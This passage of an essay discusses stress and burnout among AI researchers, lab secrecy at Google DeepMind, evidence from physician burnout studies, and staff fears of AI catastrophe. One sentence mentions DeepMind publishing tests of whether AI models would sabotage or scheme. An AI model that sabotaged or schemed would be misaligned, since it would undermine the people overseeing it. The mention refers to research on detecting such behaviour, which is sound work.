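Google DeepMind was still publishing in 2026. Its publications list for March to June includes tests of whether AI models would sabotage or scheme, a study of retraining for American workers and a paper on whether AI can be conscious. Judging by their titles, few of these would help a rival train a better LLM. Stephanie Chan and several of her 2022 co-authors also published a study of in-context learning in 2025. So research that explains models seems easier to publish than research that improves them. This is awkward for scientists, because the work that is relevant by Hill's standard is also the most likely to stay secret.

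### The case for secrecy and the case for openness

The commercial argument for secrecy is that the company pays for the experiments, and a rival that reads the results gets them for almost nothing. There is also a safety argument. *Hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applauds labs that keep their research private, because publishing it feeds an arms race that the writer expects would kill everyone. A reader who finds that much too pessimistic could still want a lab to withhold a result that would help criminals. The post also praises DeepMind, though the writer only suspected that the lab was avoiding publication.

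Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian startup that builds AI tools for science, told The Next Web that researchers everywhere would have less access to DeepMind's work, and that it was hard to imagine the lab releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her own company benefits when others publish. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, and more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it. But it is not an obvious target for rules about generative AI, and the Transformer would have been a stronger example. A change in what DeepMind works on may do more than the rules to prevent another AlphaFold. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* cites a Financial Times finding from July 2026 that the lab had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors within a year.

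Neither argument for secrecy justifies hiding a model's faults for long. A short delay can be sensible if a weakness is dangerous and the model's owner needs time to fix it. After that, the public and other safety researchers have more to gain from knowing about it than criminals do. Yet Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the researchers who spoke to the Financial Times said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, and work that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's.

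In November 2026 some DeepMind employees in London objected to a different restriction, a contract clause against criticising the company. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report, describes a discussion group in which dozens of staff debated the clause and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. One employee said the public had a right to know about such a fast-changing technology. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) calls the arrangement a "censorship regime", though it is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. The dispute is about criticism, not scientific papers, but a researcher who thought the company had suppressed a paper for commercial reasons might hesitate to say so in public. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google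 says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

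## The essay's advice and the debate about lab culture

Hill's advice fills only about a hundred words at the end of the essay. He says that social anxiety, like the other forms of stress he describes, "can be overcome". He advises people to turn first to "natural support networks" such as family and friends who don't work in AI. The second step, which he calls critical, is for everyone in the field to start and sustain a candid conversation about stress. Hill asks readers to tweet or comment with their own experiences, and hopes that AI research can become compassionate and kind as well as intellectually challenging.

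The advice about friends fits his story of the birthday party, where he noticed the queue among the guests he knew least well. His close friends presumably knew when not to talk about AI.

Hill's case for candour comes from his illness, when knowing that he was not alone was one of the few things that gave him hope. He wanted readers who were suffering to know that they weren't alone either. He admits that sharing his insights "will not solve the problems in general", and he does not offer conversation as a treatment for severe illness, for which he had professional help himself.

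Candour is difficult in a competitive lab. The first person in a team to admit to struggling takes a risk, because a manager may remember it when choosing people for the next big project. Hill writes that his employers understood his situation "(and my value to the company)", a frank aside that suggests why a new recruit might hesitate to speak as freely as a senior scientist.

Hill doesn't ask employers for specific changes, such as shorter hours, smaller teams, a right to medical leave or clearer rules on publication. A company could therefore agree with the whole essay without changing anything. Perhaps he saw no need for such requests, since his own employers had treated him well, or perhaps he simply wanted to address his colleagues.

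The gap between cause and remedy is widest for social anxiety. Companies decide how big their teams are, whether to spread them across continents and how often to reorganise them, yet Hill advises the anxious person to find support elsewhere and everyone to talk more. Some socially anxious people may find it easier to write a comment than to speak in a meeting, but posting publicly about their own anxiety is still a lot to ask.

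### Responses and proposals for reform

There is little public evidence of how many people read the essay when it came out, and much of the discussion followed Hill's death. A colleague he had mentored then compiled an unsigned reading list of his work. Its five entries include his account of why Transformers suit language, his advice on writing a paper and his thoughts on mental health in research. The colleague urges anyone who is struggling to reach out for help, and says there are always ways to make things significantly better.

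Elisa G. de Lope, who also wrote after Hill died, had expected a technical article about research in big labs and found the essay profoundly moving. She goes further than Hill by asking whether people should "rethink the systems" they have built around AI work. Her example is the job market for researchers, where publications help people get grants, internships, jobs and access to computing power. Employers insist they don't count papers, but she observes that successful candidates rarely have just a few. She also blames "corporate greed" for making researchers love their work less, while Hill says only that the forces behind rising pay can have this effect.

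Hill was not the first to describe the strain. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Nathan Lambert wrote that everyone he knew in AI had felt its effects, in both universities and companies. His Interconnects post, *Behind the curtain*, lists burnout, ambition, noise, influencers, the chance of getting rich and ethical worries among the causes. New models and products were arriving almost daily, and established researchers were ready to leave for companies or start their own. *AI Fatigue*, a later essay in Communications of the ACM, is by a practitioner who had compared experiences with colleagues, much as Hill wanted people to do. They were excited about the field and exhausted by trying to keep up with it.

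TechCrunch reported more concrete proposals in January 2025: fewer academic conferences, pauses in paper submissions, reasonable working hours and mental health leave. The first two would mostly help people in de Lope's position, who need publications to get a job. They would do much less for someone at a frontier lab whose deadline is the next model release. The other two would require action by employers, which Hill left out of his advice.

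Lambert's later post, *Burning Out*, gives employers a selfish reason to listen. It compares AI research with competitive sport, where athletes treat rest as part of training. Lambert thinks mental sharpness can decline faster than physical performance without rest, and that overwork pushes researchers towards narrower and less creative ideas. If he is right, a lab loses less than its managers fear when staff go home. But he also writes that training for 20 hours a week as a full-time student can feel easy to someone who loves it, and that many of OpenAI's core staff seem to love their work in the same way. These people may not want their hours limited.

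### What reduces burnout in other jobs

Researchers have tested ways of reducing burnout much more thoroughly in doctors than in AI staff. Individual measures, such as courses in mindfulness or communication, help the worker cope. Organisational measures change the work, and *Incidence and Factors Associated with Burnout in Anesthesiology* gives lighter schedules, closer supervision and more say in decisions as examples. Hill's advice is closer to the individual measures, since people can follow it without any change to their jobs.

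The best-known comparison is *Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* by Panagioti and colleagues (2017), which pooled 19 controlled studies covering about 1,550 doctors. The studies used different scales, so the paper converted each result into a standardised mean difference, the gap between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Overall, the interventions reduced burnout by 0.29 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a 54-point scale of emotional exhaustion.

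Organisational measures reduced burnout more than individual ones, by 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.62) compared with 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32). If burnout scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means that the average doctor in the treated group is less burned out than about 67% of the untreated group. The figure is about 57% for an effect of 0.18, and it would be 50% if there were no effect. The individual measures helped, but most of the doctors who received them would have noticed little difference.

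This comparison is weaker than a trial that randomly assigns some hospitals to change their rotas and others to teach mindfulness. The organisational studies were in the minority and took place in different hospitals with different doctors, so differences other than the type of measure could explain part of the gap.

Other reviews mostly agree with Panagioti and colleagues. *Contribution of a positive psychology-based conceptual framework in reducing physician burnout* (2021) covers 22 studies. In its count of results, six of nine studies that changed hours, staffing or workload reported a significant benefit, compared with four of twelve that targeted doctors. The one study that combined both approaches also reported a significant benefit. Elsewhere the review counts eight and thirteen studies in the first two groups, so it classifies one study inconsistently. These counts don't show how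 large the benefits were. *Wellness*, an overview of such reviews for emergency doctors, describes the usual gains as small but statistically significant, and reports that a few reviews rate organisational measures at least as highly as individual ones.

On the other side, *Psychosocial interventions for managing occupational stress and burnout among medical doctors* (2017) reports mixed results from measures that changed only the organisation. It also argues that such measures have limited potential in medicine, because no reorganisation can remove the risk that a doctor's decisions may kill a patient. That is a good reason to combine support for individuals with organisational changes, including changes to exhausting rotas.

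*Intervention to Promote Physician Well-being, Job Satisfaction, and Professionalism* (West and colleagues, 2014) tested something close to Hill's idea of a candid conversation. The study randomly assigned 74 doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to small discussion groups or a control group. The discussion groups met with a facilitator for an hour every other week for nine months, and mixed shared experience with reflection and mindfulness. Three months after the meetings ended, the share of doctors with high "depersonalisation", the detachment that forms part of burnout, had fallen by 15.5 percentage points in the discussion groups and risen by 0.8 points in the control group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in stress, symptoms of depression or job satisfaction.

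This result gives some support to Hill's point about not being alone. Talking seems to have helped doctors feel less detached, though it didn't make the job less stressful. The clinic also paid for the hour. An AI lab could likewise give people time to talk during the working day, rather than leave them to start the conversation on social media after a 12-hour shift.

The evidence for wellbeing schemes outside medicine is less encouraging. Fleming (2024), in *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions*, used survey data on 46,336 workers in 233 British organisations to compare people who had used resilience training, mindfulness, wellbeing apps and similar schemes with colleagues who hadn't. Except for those who did volunteer work, participants were no better off on a range of wellbeing measures. But the survey measured people only once, so a scheme that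 worked could still look useless if the most stressed people were the ones who signed up. Fleming's result is therefore compatible with a small benefit like the one in the doctors' trials, but hard to reconcile with a large one.

Working conditions also seem to matter more than people's lives outside work. *Factors Associated With Burnout and Stress in Trainee Physicians* (2020) combines 48 studies of 36,266 trainee doctors. Trainees who reported problems such as excessive demands or a dysfunctional workplace were about twice as likely to report burnout or stress. Most non-work factors had weaker and less reliable associations. Burnout may itself explain some of the link with working conditions, since an exhausted trainee is likely to judge the same hospital more harshly.

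### Would the same measures work in an AI lab?

The results carry over to AI labs only in part. Trainee doctors work an assigned rota, so a hospital can cut their hours by shortening it. Many AI researchers choose to stay late because they fear that a rival will reach a result first, and they could keep working from home at weekends even if their lab announced a 45-hour week. Doctors' burnout scores also don't measure the effect of sudden wealth, or of not knowing whether a company will publish your work.

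Competition also makes changes to the work riskier. A hospital can usually hire more staff without falling behind its competitors, but the head of a frontier lab who slows the work down may expect to lose customers, investors and researchers to a company that doesn't. That is an argument for several labs acting together, though Lambert's point about rest suggests that a lab that slowed down alone might lose less than its head expects.

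Labs have more control over their deadlines than hospitals do, because executives can move a release date but doctors can't postpone a heart attack. Labs could also keep a team together after a release, or tell scientists at the start of a project whether they will be able to publish it. Neither change would require anyone to work less, and each addresses a complaint Hill makes. No one seems to have tested either change, so I can't say whether they would help. A large lab with dozens of teams could run a trial quite cheaply by introducing a change in some teams before others.

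### Responsibility for what?

Hill never explains what the "responsibility" of his title is for. The essay discusses responsibility mainly in terms of a model's performance and the company's profits, rather than what AI systems do to the world. Hill says nothing about AI causing a catastrophe, and when he mentions its long-term effects at all, he is hopeful about them.

Hill must have known about the risk of extinction from AI, since Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed a public statement in May 2023 saying that reducing it should be a global priority. The essay doesn't discuss it. Hill may not have shared the worry, or may have thought it belonged in a different essay.

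Other people in the field had already connected stress with harm. Lambert's 2023 list included ethical worries. In *Responsible AI has a burnout problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2022), Melissa Heikkilä reported that the people companies employ to make AI systems safer and fairer often did draining work with little support. Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's work on AI ethics, told Heikkilä she had taken medical leave because of stress.

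By 2026, more of the fear was about catastrophe. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a week in February when an Anthropic researcher left, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns. Hieu Pham, another OpenAI employee, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

In September the Financial Times reported on distress at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. According to ETNews' Korean summary, *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”* ("Are we making a monster?", 2026), several staff had taken leave for mental health reasons or had professional counselling. Four people familiar with the matter pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how quickly the technology was improving and spreading.

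These employees don't fit Hill's account very well. They work for the government, so their tests don't earn them AI company bonuses or raise their employer's share price. Competition between the companies still affects them, because release schedules help determine when they have to work hardest. It is hard to say how much of their distress comes from overwork and how much from fear. Extra staff would help with the overwork, but the fear could grow with every test that finds something alarming, even on a comfortable schedule.

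Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic the same month, explicitly over the issue of responsibility. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither company was acting responsibly (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Nolan (2026) used his accusation that the companies were risking everyone's lives in a Fortune headline. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, quote his claim that the people building AI believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

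Coxon then told the BBC that staff still at the labs were frightened too. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports his view that without a slowdown soon there is "a strong chance" of AI ending humanity in the near term. He has worked at two of the leading labs, so he is well placed to know what colleagues say in private. But he is one person describing the views of thousands, and those who agreed with him may have been the most likely to confide in him.

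Some of the people who stayed share at least part of his concern. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Hiscott and Hendrycks write that the chief executives of frontier companies also called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* were calmer, arguing that the incidents already on record warrant tighter oversight rather than panic.

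None of this measures stress. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10% without losing sleep over it, especially if they believe their work is lowering it, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible can still be stressed by other things, such as a benchmark score. Estimates like Hubinger's show that serious people in the labs consider catastrophe possible, which makes Coxon's description of frightened colleagues more plausible, but they don't show how many are frightened.

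The two kinds of responsibility also call for different help. If a researcher worries about letting the team down before a release, a later deadline or a few days off may be enough. If she thinks the model could kill people, rest and sympathy won't make it any safer. She needs evidence that the danger is smaller than she thinks, or some power to reduce it. Hospitals that try to prevent burnout sometimes give doctors more say in decisions. The equivalent in a lab would be giving researchers a real say in whether to release a model, a much larger concession than anything in Hill's essay.
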